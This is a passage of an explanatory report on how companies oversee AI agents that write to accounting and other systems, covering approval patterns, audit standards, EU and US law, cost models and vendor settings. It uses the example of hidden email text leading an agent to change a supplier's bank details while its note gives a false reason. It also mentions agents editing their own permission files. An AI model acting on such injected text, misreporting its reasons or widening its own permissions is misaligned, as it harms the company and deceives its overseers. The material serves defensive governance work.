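The note is much weaker as proof of why the agent acted. A language model generates its explanation as more text rather than reading it from the computation that produced the write. Suppose hidden text in an email led the agent to change a supplier's bank details. Its note might read "supplier confirmed new account" and omit the hidden text. An investigator can check whether the supplier confirmed the account, but even if it did, that doesn't prove the confirmation caused the change.

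Keeping the inputs allows a better test. The investigator can give the agent the same email 20 times on a separate test system, and then 20 more times with the hidden text removed. If the agent changes the bank details in 18 of the runs with the text and in none without it, the text very probably caused the original change. The test requires the full instructions, the documents the agent read, the results its tools returned and the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn. A gate with fixed rules is easier to examine, because the same inputs and rule version should always give the same decision.

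An agent's stated reasons are reliable evidence only of what the supervisor read, and only if the approval screen displayed them. A false but convincing reason may explain why a careful person approved a bad write, so the company should keep the exact wording along with the other evidence the supervisor was shown.

Keeping everything reduces privacy, since an agent's notes may quote personal details from emails. Thareja and colleagues store prompts, responses and the arguments of tool calls only for users who opt in. An accounts department can't make the arguments optional, because they contain the write. It can store the agent's reasons in a separate field labelled as model output and delete them sooner than the write records, as long as it keeps any reason a supervisor saw before approving the write.

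## What laws and audit standards require

The law partly determines how long a company must keep these records and whether a person must approve a write before it commits. Most binding rules require a result, such as reliable accounts or effective oversight, and let the company choose when a person intervenes. A few rules on payments, medicines and securities require a person's approval in advance. Official guidance on agents is stricter than the law in places, but it is not binding.

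### Internal control over US financial reporting

The US Securities Exchange Act requires public companies to have accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A supervisor who approves one invoice gives specific authorization, while a policy that lets the agent post invoices of up to $5,000 from known suppliers gives general authorization. The Act therefore doesn't require a person to approve every write, and all three patterns can comply.

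At larger public companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on these controls. Auditors do this under *AS 2201*, a standard issued by their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under the standard, they choose which controls to test by how well the controls address the risk of a misstatement, regardless of whether they are labelled preventive or detective. A post-action audit can therefore count as much as pre-approval if it finds errors in time.

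The auditor first tests the design. If competent people with the right authority carried out the control as prescribed, would it prevent or detect material errors, meaning errors large enough to matter to investors? The auditor then tests whether the control works in practice. AS 2201 ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff (never enough alone), watching them, inspecting documents and repeating the control. For the three patterns, the tests might look like this:

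| Pattern | Test of the design | Test of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking pre-approval | Can a write reach the ledger without approval? | Compare a sample of approved invoices with the suppliers' documents again |
| Post-action audit | Would the review find a material error before the company reports its results? | Rerun the selection, repeat some reviews and trace bad verdicts to corrections |
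| Plan-level approval | Do the limits prevent material errors, and who looks for errors within them? | Attempt writes outside the grant and check the closing report against the ledger |

An auditor who inspected the approval of invoice 7731 would find a valid record and would discover the wrong amount only by repeating the comparison. A single miss doesn't necessarily make the control ineffective, because the standard doesn't require perfection. But a gate that the agent could bypass is a deficiency even if the agent has never bypassed it, because severity depends on what could go wrong.

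AS 2201 also requires a control that compensates for another's weakness to be precise enough to catch a material error. Sampling can meet this test over a year even if each day's sample is small. Suppose the reviewer checks one dollar in every 10,000 on each of 250 working days. If she finds no errors in a day, she can be 95 percent confident that the day's invoices are overstated by no more than about 29,500 dollars. If she finds none all year, the limit at the same confidence is only about 30,000 dollars for the whole year's 147.5 million dollars of invoices. As before, this assumes that she recognises every error and that no invoice is missing.

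The standard generally treats automated controls as lower-risk than manual ones if the company controls access and changes to the software. That reasoning fits a gate with fixed rules better than one that relies on a language model, which may judge the same invoice differently on two occasions. The auditor also needs to see a new control operate for long enough to test it, so a company shouldn't install its gate in the last week of the financial year.

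### Segregation of duties across several systems

AS 2201 dates from 2007 and has no separate rule for AI agents. It recommends a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction from its origin through every system to the financial records. Walkthroughs are a good way to find conflicts that don't show up in any single system.

*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes such a conflict at an unnamed technology company. One agent closes sales in Salesforce, a second posts the revenue in Oracle, a third buys outside services in SAP, and a fourth updates sales commissions in Workday. Each agent has only the permissions that its own system's security team approved. After nine months, an internal audit finds 87 cases in which the commission exceeded the profit on the deal.

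Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, a consultancy that advises on these controls, and they give no source for the case, so it is best read as an illustration. Four human departments could have made the same mistake if nobody compared the commission with the full cost of the deal. Acciarri and Sullivan's recommendation to check duties along the whole chain of transactions is still sound.

The accounts-payable agent could create a more direct conflict if it can register a supplier in the purchasing system, post an invoice in the ledger and release a payment in the banking system. Reviewing access one system at a time would reveal only one ordinary permission in each. Together, the three would let an agent misled by an email create a false supplier and pay it. The company therefore has to list each agent's permissions across all its systems. It should do the same for each clerk who instructs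 agents, because a clerk could use several agents to do what no single account allows.

Splitting the work between two agents helps less than splitting it between two people. A second agent may catch some mistakes, but both can fail at once if they use the same model, read the same email or are controlled by the same administrator. AS 2201 doesn't settle whether two agents count as separate parties.

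Blocking pre-approval by an independent supervisor clearly separates duties. Plan-level approval also does so if the supervisor neither wrote the plan nor instructed the agent. Post-action audit doesn't separate duties before the agent writes to the system. Under AS 2201, a smaller company with few accounting staff may use alternative controls, which the auditor must then evaluate, but the case for relying on post-action audit as one is weak for payments because a later review can't stop them.

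### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties on logging and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. In employment, these include systems for selecting candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and evaluating workers' performance. An agent that ranks applicants is therefore normally covered, but one that updates a home address in a personnel file probably isn't. Posting supplier invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on this classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

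These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The duties for employment systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The duties for AI covered by the product legislation listed in Annex I, such as medical device law, start on 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

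Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to over-trust it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

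Neither article generally requires approval before each write. For remote biometric identification, however, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, two people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Since the legislators required prior approval in that case, they probably left it out elsewhere on purpose.

Blocking pre-approval can satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act if the reviewer is able to judge the decision and refuse it. Post-action audit may be enough where someone can reverse the write before it harms anyone, but it is hard to defend when the write dismisses an employee. The Act does not settle whether plan-level approval is enough. A manager who approves the criteria for ranking 500 applicants but never looks at the results has little ability to override individual errors. Article 26 requires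 the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, which can narrow these choices. For example, if the instructions require approval of every rejection, a later audit isn't enough.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 12 expressly requires the log to identify the person who checked a result only for biometric identification systems. A company using another kind of high-risk system that recorded only the minimum might therefore be unable to prove that anyone checked its results.

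### Decisions about people under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies and isn't limited to high-risk AI. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing someone a job would normally count as such a decision, but posting a routine invoice normally wouldn't, even when the supplier is a sole trader and therefore a natural person.

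A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a person clicks to approve it. For human review to take a decision outside the article, guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018 require meaningful involvement by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A recruiter who approves one of an agent's rejections every six seconds would have trouble meeting that standard. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on the score. An agent's ranking of candidates could raise the same issue if recruiters nearly always follow it.

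Blocking pre-approval keeps a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if the review is genuine. Under post-action audit, the decision takes effect before anyone reviews it, so the company needs one of the Article's three exceptions: necessity for a contract, authorisation by law or explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the affected person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Auditing a random sample doesn't meet this requirement, because the sample may not include the person who objects.

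Article 22 doesn't mention plan-level approval. But a manager who approved only a general rule hasn't considered the data of each person the agent later rejects, so it is safer to treat those rejections as automated decisions.

### Rules that fix the form of an approval

EU payment law comes closest to requiring the binding described earlier. Under Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a payer who authenticates a remote electronic payment must see its amount and payee, and the resulting authentication code is valid only for that amount and payee. For a batch of payments, the code must be valid only for the total amount and the specified payees.

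If the regulation applied to the example's payment run, the supervisor could authenticate all 120 payments at once, totaling 177,000 dollars. If the agent then dropped the three payments to the changed account, the total would fall to 165,000 dollars and she would have to authenticate again. The company should finish its last check of the bank details before she authenticates. Approving an exact list of payments fits the batch rule, but approving a budget with payees to be chosen later doesn't, and neither does reviewing payments after they are made.

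Large companies may face a weaker requirement. Banks can skip this authentication for dedicated corporate payment systems if the national authority is satisfied that those systems are at least as secure. The company's own controls and its agreement with the bank then determine whether a person approves the run. Authentication also can't detect a false account number already in the supplier file.

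In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 governs electronic records required by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including many drug-manufacturing records. A signed record must show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. The signature must be linked to the record so that nobody can readily move it to another. Each signature must also belong to one individual, so an agent can prepare a record but can't sign it. Part 11 also requires a secure, time-stamped audit trail in which changes don't hide earlier entries, although the FDA said in 2003 that it would not enforce some of these requirements strictly.

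Other FDA rules, not Part 11, determine when a signature is necessary. One of them requires a drug manufacturer's quality control unit to review and approve the production records before the manufacturer releases a batch. Only blocking pre-approval satisfies that rule. The manufacturer can still let the agent make earlier entries without individual approval, unless another rule requires a signature on them.

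FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, has a similar rule for one kind of write. Under Rule 4515, a firm may change the account name on a customer's order only after a registered principal (a qualified supervisor) has been personally informed of the essential facts and has then approved the change in writing. Auditing a sample of changes afterwards or giving blanket approval in advance would not meet that requirement.

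NIST's *SP 800-53*, a catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies, includes "dual authorization", which requires two authorised individuals to approve an action before it happens. An agent does not count as an individual, so two people must approve a write it proposes under this control. The control binds an agency only if the agency selects it, and the agency also chooses which actions it covers. The catalogue has specific versions for deleting backups and audit records.

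### Retention periods

The minimum periods differ so much that a company can't safely choose one for all its logs:

| Rule | Records | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least six months |
| FINRA Rule 4515 | Facts behind an approved change of account name | At least three years |
| US SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokerage firms' ledgers | At least six years |
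| US SEC Rule 2-06 | Auditors' own records of an audit | Seven years |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Audit trail of a record | At least as long as the record itself |
| GDPR, Article 5 | Personal data | No longer than necessary for its purpose |

The Part 11 approach of keeping audit trails at least as long as the records they cover is a sensible default elsewhere, because a ledger entry is hard to explain without its approval record. But the GDPR limits how long personal details in an agent's notes can be kept, which is another reason to store the notes separately.

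### Official guidance written for agents

The strictest advice comes from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends that agents never carry out high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, without prior human approval. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, without input from the agent.

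The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out letting an agent change bank details even with a supervisor's approval. But the same document describes controls for high-stakes actions, including human approval as well as agreement among several agents, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks. They accept auditing and reversing actions afterwards as one of several points of human control.

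Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives companies more choice. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes four levels of human involvement, from approval of every action to observation with a possible audit afterwards. It advises prior approval for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, and lists payments among the irreversible ones. If the approver can't be reached, the software should refuse the action by default.

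One of IMDA's case studies suggests that this approval can cover a whole plan. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that defines which employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and the maximum bank transfer. Hardware then blocks anything outside those limits. The credential is in effect a grant. The account comes from the company and includes no error rates.

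In another case study, the software company Dayos sorts its internal IT requests into three tiers. The agent handles 60 percent of tickets without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. Another 30 percent need an engineer's approval before the agent acts, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10 percent. The first tier includes access requests, which Dayos describes as fully reversible. The company can withdraw access, but someone who wrongly had it for two weeks may have copied the files.

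FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists agents acting without human approval as a risk and suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the loop, but it doesn't specify which actions need approval. FINRA's separate post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, says it creates no new requirements. Firms must still follow existing rules, including Rule 3110, which requires a reasonably designed supervisory system, and Rule 4515 on account names.

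In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting the *SP 800-53* controls for single agents and groups of agents. Its concept paper outlined the uses to be covered but set no general rule on which writes need prior approval.

In a dispute, a company that let an agent change bank details without approval would have to explain why it ignored published guidance on high-impact actions, even if no statute required the approval. Following the guidance doesn't guarantee legal compliance, however. A supervisor who approves every rejection of a job applicant without reading it nominally follows the guidance but may still breach Article 22.

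## Choosing and combining the patterns for different kinds of write

Where the law doesn't require a particular pattern, a company can choose by cost. A short calculation gives a rough idea of which pattern is cheapest for a given type of write.

### The expected cost of one write

The inputs below are invented. They value a reviewer's time at one dollar a minute.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invoice | Change of bank details |
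|---|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that a write is wrong | 1% | 0.2% |
| L | Loss from an error that nobody catches | $300 | $50,000 |
| c | Cost of one review | $2 | $15 |
| w | Cost of the delay while a write waits | $0.50 | $5 |
| d | Catch rate | 50% | 90% |
| k | Cost of a reversal, including harm done before it | $30 | $100 |
| q | Share of the loss that a reversal recovers | 95% | 20% |

Let s be the share of writes that a reviewer audits. For a plan, let C be the cost of approving it, m the number of writes in it, and b the share of errors that the plan review or the limits stop. The expected cost per write is then:

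Prior approval: c + w + p(1 − d)L

Audit: sc + p[sd(k + (1 − q)L) + (1 − sd)L]

Plan-level approval: C/m + p(1 − b)L

In the audit formula, a reviewer finds an error with probability sd. The company then pays for the reversal and loses what it can't recover. If the reviewer doesn't find the error, the company bears the whole loss.

| | Invoice | Change of bank details |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $3.00 | $100 |
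| Prior approval | $4.00 | $30 |
| Audit of every write | $3.73 | $97 |
| Audit of a 10% sample | $3.07 | $100 |

Prior approval and a full audit use the same amount of review and miss the same errors, so those terms cancel. Prior approval is cheaper whenever

w < pd(k + (1 − q)L).

The left side is the cost of waiting, and the right side is the expected damage that remains when a reviewer catches an error late. For an invoice, waiting costs 50 cents and the remaining damage is 23 cents, so audit is cheaper. For bank details, waiting costs $5 and the remaining damage is $72. Audit would be cheaper there only if the company could recover more than about 95 percent of a diverted payment. The company could reach that rate by blocking all payments to the new account until someone had reviewed the change, but that would move the wait from the change to the payment.

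Approving bank details pays for itself only if the reviewer catches more than 20 percent of the false accounts. At the 13.6 percent that Anthropic's testers achieved, a $20 approval would prevent less than $14 of loss, so the approval is worth its cost only with the phone call.

Suppose a supervisor spends 30 minutes approving a plan to post 120 invoices, which comes to 25 cents per invoice. Plan approval then beats the 10 percent sample once b exceeds about 6 percent. Automatic checks for duplicates and unusual amounts might stop that many errors on their own.

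With the inputs in the table, the cheapest way to handle an individual invoice, apart from using a plan, is to skip review. Reviewing a 10 percent sample costs 7 cents more per invoice, or $29 a day, but these averages leave out the main reason for sampling.

### Repeated errors and very large losses

The calculation treats errors as independent, with an average of four wrong invoices among each day's 400. The same 1 percent average could also come from a faulty update that makes all 400 invoices wrong on one day in a hundred. A reviewer who checks five invoices an hour and catches half the errors would very probably notice in the first round, after about 55 wrong invoices. Even if the company never repaired those 55, sampling would cut the average cost from $3 an invoice to about 60 cents, including the cost of the review.

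*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts this effect into a formula. If c_r is the cost of a review, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β a measure of how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is

a* = (c_r − h) / (2βh),

provided the result lies between 0 and 1. If β is zero, the best policy is to review either everything or nothing. When the harm is a third of the review cost, the example in the book's model gives a* = 0.78, so people should review about a fifth of the actions.

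Reviewing one of the invoices costs $2 and saves $1.28 on average. If h is $1.28, a 10 percent sample is best when β is about 0.32, meaning that errors that spread make each unreviewed invoice about 28 percent more harmful. A company can estimate c_r and h from its records, but it would have to guess β. The formula is presented as a conceptual model, without supporting data.

Averages can also hide losses that a company couldn't absorb. A company that handles 20 changes of bank details a day handles 5,000 a year, of which ten are false. A supervisor who catches 90 percent of those misses one a year on average, for an expected loss of $50,000, but has a 26 percent chance of missing two or more. If one such loss would leave the company unable to pay its staff, it needs a limit on the size of the loss as well as a good reviewer. It could, for example, pay no more than $1,000 to a new account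 until the supplier confirms the money has arrived.

Finally, fraudsters can change p. If they learn that invoices under $5,000 don't need approval, they will send invoices for $4,900. The company should therefore recalculate the error rate separately for amounts just below each limit.

### Sorting writes by risk

*Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues for spending reviewers' limited time where it improves results most. In the example, each dollar spent on review before the commit prevents $6 of loss from false bank details but only 75 cents from wrong invoices.

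The same model can divide the invoices among themselves. With the other inputs unchanged, auditing every invoice becomes worthwhile when an error would cost more than about $450, and prior approval becomes cheaper than a full audit above $1,400. Errors on the average invoice of $1,475 cost $300, or about a fifth of its value. If that ratio holds for larger invoices, the company should:

- audit only a sample of the invoices under about $2,200;
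- audit every invoice between $2,200 and $6,900;
- approve larger invoices in advance.

The company's existing $5,000 limit is close enough. At that amount, prior approval and a full audit cost within ten cents of each other.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that software can apply. The rule sends an action to a person if any of three conditions holds: the estimated probability of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or it costs more than a set amount. Even if a fraudster misleads the agent into overestimating its chance of success, irreversible or expensive actions still go to a person. Since reversibility changes with time, the company should classify a write by whether it will still be reversible when someone is likely to review it.

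When an action's reversibility score is low, Kang and colleagues' software can also ask for a person's consent instead of refusing. The simple version of this check looks for a word of agreement in the user's recent messages and approves the action if it finds one. A clerk who had written "yes" to something else could therefore approve a write she had never seen. Kang and colleagues report comparative results only for the version that refuses.

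How often a write occurs matters as well as how risky it is. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) adds up the cost of every decision in a case, with a higher cost for those sent to a person and a penalty for errors in the rest. A rule that looks harmless can take up a lot of staff time if it applies often. If 15 percent of 400 daily invoices lack a purchase order number, asking a person about each would add 60 questions, or two hours of work, every day.

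### Four checks in sequence

A deployment can combine all three patterns by passing each write through several checks. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that applies refusal rules first, then rules that allow low-risk actions, and sends the rest to a person. The refusal rules have to come first so that a permission added later can't override them. A deployment can also add an automated reviewer between these rules and the person.

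Suppose the company's agent proposes 400 invoices:

1. Fixed rules refuse four exact duplicates.
2. The gate compares the other 396 with the day's grant and sends 20 that fall outside it to a supervisor.
3. An automated reviewer compares the remaining 376 with the suppliers' documents and flags 14.
4. The supervisor decides on those 34 invoices, which takes 68 minutes.

The other 362 commit without anyone seeing them, and a reviewer later audits 40 of them, which takes 80 minutes. The company spends about two and a half hours a day on review instead of more than 13.

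The automated reviewer in this example catches 80 percent of the errors, wrongly flags 3 percent of the sound invoices and costs two cents per invoice. If the supervisor recognises half of the flagged errors, the model gives an expected cost of $1.91 per invoice, less than either prior approval or an audit. About one in five flagged invoices is wrong, compared with one in 100 overall, which may also keep the supervisor more alert. But she can't learn from the flagged invoices what the automated reviewer misses, so the later sample has to include invoices it passed.

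For bank details, the automated reviewer should be able to refuse a change or add a warning but never approve one, because a fraudster's email can mislead it too.

The gate can approve, hold or refuse a write, but it can also change the write's arguments, reduce the agent's permissions or postpone an action until a condition is met, as in Tallam's design.

Vendors have begun to sell automated review as part of the approval process. Microsoft is previewing approvals that combine AI and human stages in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. Cloud Wars quotes a Microsoft product manager as saying that people remain in control because they "can veto approval decisions". Buyers should check whether the process waits for the human reviewer's answer.

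### A delay during which a person may veto

A veto delay, such as the 30-minute timer described at the start, lets a write commit unless someone objects. Nobody has to approve routine writes, and a person who objects in time prevents an error instead of having to reverse it.

The weakness is that silence counts as consent. Let v be the probability that a reviewer examines the announcement in time. If the delay costs the same as before, the expected cost is

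vc + w + p(1 − vd)L.

For bank details, this comes to 105 − 75v dollars. If the supervisor examines every announcement, the cost is $30, the same as for prior approval. If she misses half of them, it rises to $67.50. A fraudster can make her more likely to miss one by sending the request on the evening before a holiday, so the waiting period should count only working hours.

A veto delay is better suited to writes where a missed deadline would do more harm than most errors, such as renewing an insurance policy at last year's price. It can also follow an approval. After the supervisor approves a supplier's new bank account, the system could notify the supplier at its old contact address and wait two days before the first payment. The supplier knows best whether the change is genuine and may catch a fraud that the supervisor missed.

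### The invented company's rules

Applied to the accounts-payable agent, these results lead to the following arrangement:

| Write class | Before the commit | After the commit |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice up to $5,000 from a supplier on file | Daily grant with a value cap, then automated review | Hourly sample; every invoice above $2,200 before its payment date |
| Invoice above $5,000, or a supplier's first | Blocking pre-approval | Included in the sample |
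| Change of bank details | Blocking pre-approval with a phone call | Two-day delay and a low cap on the first payment |
| Payment run | Plan-level approval of the exact list | Closing report compared with the bank's records |
| Change to the gate's rules, backups or logs | Refusal | Alert to an administrator |

The payment run gets plan-level approval because an audit would come too late and reviewers would probably give 120 separate prompts less attention than one list.

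If 60 invoices a day exceed $2,200, auditing them adds two hours of work. The company would save most of that time by letting the automated reviewer do the comparison and having staff read only the discrepancies. Before switching, it should measure how many errors the automated reviewer misses.

### Deployments and platform settings

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, August 2026) describes how three companies use Anthropic's automated reviewer for Claude Code. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had built a prototype that sent each proposed action to a small model. The model approved about 90 percent as routine, and anything sensitive went to a person through Slack. He shelved the prototype when Anthropic released its own version.

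All three companies kept exceptions. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands outright, and the prototype's author still checks code reviews that the agent writes for other teams. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll software company, approves each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health set the software not to approve messages to other people. These examples come from Anthropic's own customer story, which reports no error rates, but they suggest that experienced users sort actions by who or what an error would affect.

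The closest real counterpart to the invented agent is Microsoft's Payables Agent for Business Central, an accounting system. According to Microsoft's *Supervise agent activities*, agents in this system pause for a person to confirm supplier information and draft invoices. When a reviewer selects "Done", the task proceeds and the system records the reviewer's name and the date. An orange icon marks values the agent is less certain about, and a white icon marks values that are probably correct. The white icon could mislead a reviewer, because a fraudulent invoice can be perfectly legible. Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent (preview)* adds that the agent has its own user account with restricted permissions.

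A related Microsoft agent reads suppliers' emails and summarises proposed changes to purchase orders. Microsoft says it can classify each change by whether it affects stock, production or deliveries. Staff at Farmlands Cooperative, a rural supplier in New Zealand, approve these changes. Microsoft reports that the agent automates half of the purchase-order email and expects it to save about 20 hours a week. It does not report how often the summaries are wrong, although staff rely on them to decide what to approve.

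ServiceNow sets supervision for each tool, and its *Add tools and information to an AI agent* recommends supervised mode for sensitive or critical actions. In ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide*, a workflow that coordinates several agents is supervised by default, but a developer can switch it to "autopilot". The guide's sample agent looks up records and has a written instruction never to modify anything without the user's approval. It has no tool for modifying records, but if a developer added one on autopilot, that instruction would be the only safeguard against unapproved changes.

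Other platforms offer similar choices. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* divides tools into those that read, write and delete, and lets administrators choose between "always allow", "always ask" and "always deny". These categories are too coarse for accounts payable, where posting an invoice and changing a bank account are both writes. In Creatio's *Set up tool confirmation*, a rule can cover one agent or all of them, and a request that times out counts as a refusal.

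A setting can also cover less than its name suggests. Microsoft's *Run Modes* documents an agent that repairs systems on Azure, the company's cloud service. In "Review" mode, the agent asks for approval before changing Azure infrastructure but not before sending an email or posting a message. Administrators need separate rules for those actions. The defaults have also changed. In March 2026, Microsoft documented "Review" as the default for responses to incidents, and an agent-wide setting of "Review" prevented any individual task from running autonomously. By October, the default for incidents was "Autonomous", and the agent-wide setting served mainly as a fallback. A company that had relied on the earlier agent-wide limit would need to check every task again.

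### Moving a write class to lighter or stricter review

For the Azure agent, Microsoft recommends starting with "Review", watching its proposals for two to four weeks, and switching the kinds that people always approve to "Autonomous". That is reasonable for frequent, harmless tasks but would be dangerous for changes of bank details. The invented company handles 400 of these changes in four weeks, and if 0.2 percent of such requests are false, there is a 45 percent chance that all 400 are genuine. In that case, a supervisor would be right to approve them all, but the record would make the write class look safe.

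A better test uses the measured error rate. With the earlier inputs, auditing a 10 percent sample of invoices is cheaper than approving them all in advance if fewer than 1.7 percent are wrong. Suppose reviewers check all 4,000 invoices over ten working days and find 20 errors. They catch half of the errors planted to test them, so about 40 invoices, or 1 percent, were probably wrong. The company can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 1.5 percent, provided its estimate of the catch rate is right. It can then move routine invoices to sampling.

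Thareja and colleagues apply a similar principle in Pegasus AI Studio, where agents help scientists run large computations. They describe three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it can edit files in the user's project but must ask before writing elsewhere or submitting a computation. At "autopilot", it acts without asking.

The developers have not yet put any class of state-changing actions on autopilot. They first want evidence that the agent can perform the action reliably without human correction. After each failed computation, the software therefore records whether the user asked the agent for help, whether a new attempt followed and how it ended. It then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion solved the problem. The developers had no answers to analyse when they published, and most users so far have been themselves and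 their collaborators. Their restraint is sensible, but they don't yet have evidence about which actions are safe.

They also found that an agent's writes to its own configuration files need approval even when the change looks minor, because the agent might change its permissions. These writes always require a prompt. The invented company goes further and refuses them.

A write class should move to stricter review much faster than it moves to lighter review. One confirmed fraud, or an error found in several invoices on the same day, should return the class to prior approval at once. Managers can restore the lighter review after the cause has been fixed and a new set of reviewed writes meets the original standard. Writes made before the fix, or before a change to the model or the agent's main instructions, shouldn't count towards that standard because they came from a different version of the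 agent.

The company has to plan for the extra work, because after months of sampling it may have only one reviewer available. It could limit the agent to 150 invoices a day, which that reviewer could check in five hours, and have clerks enter the most urgent remaining invoices by hand.
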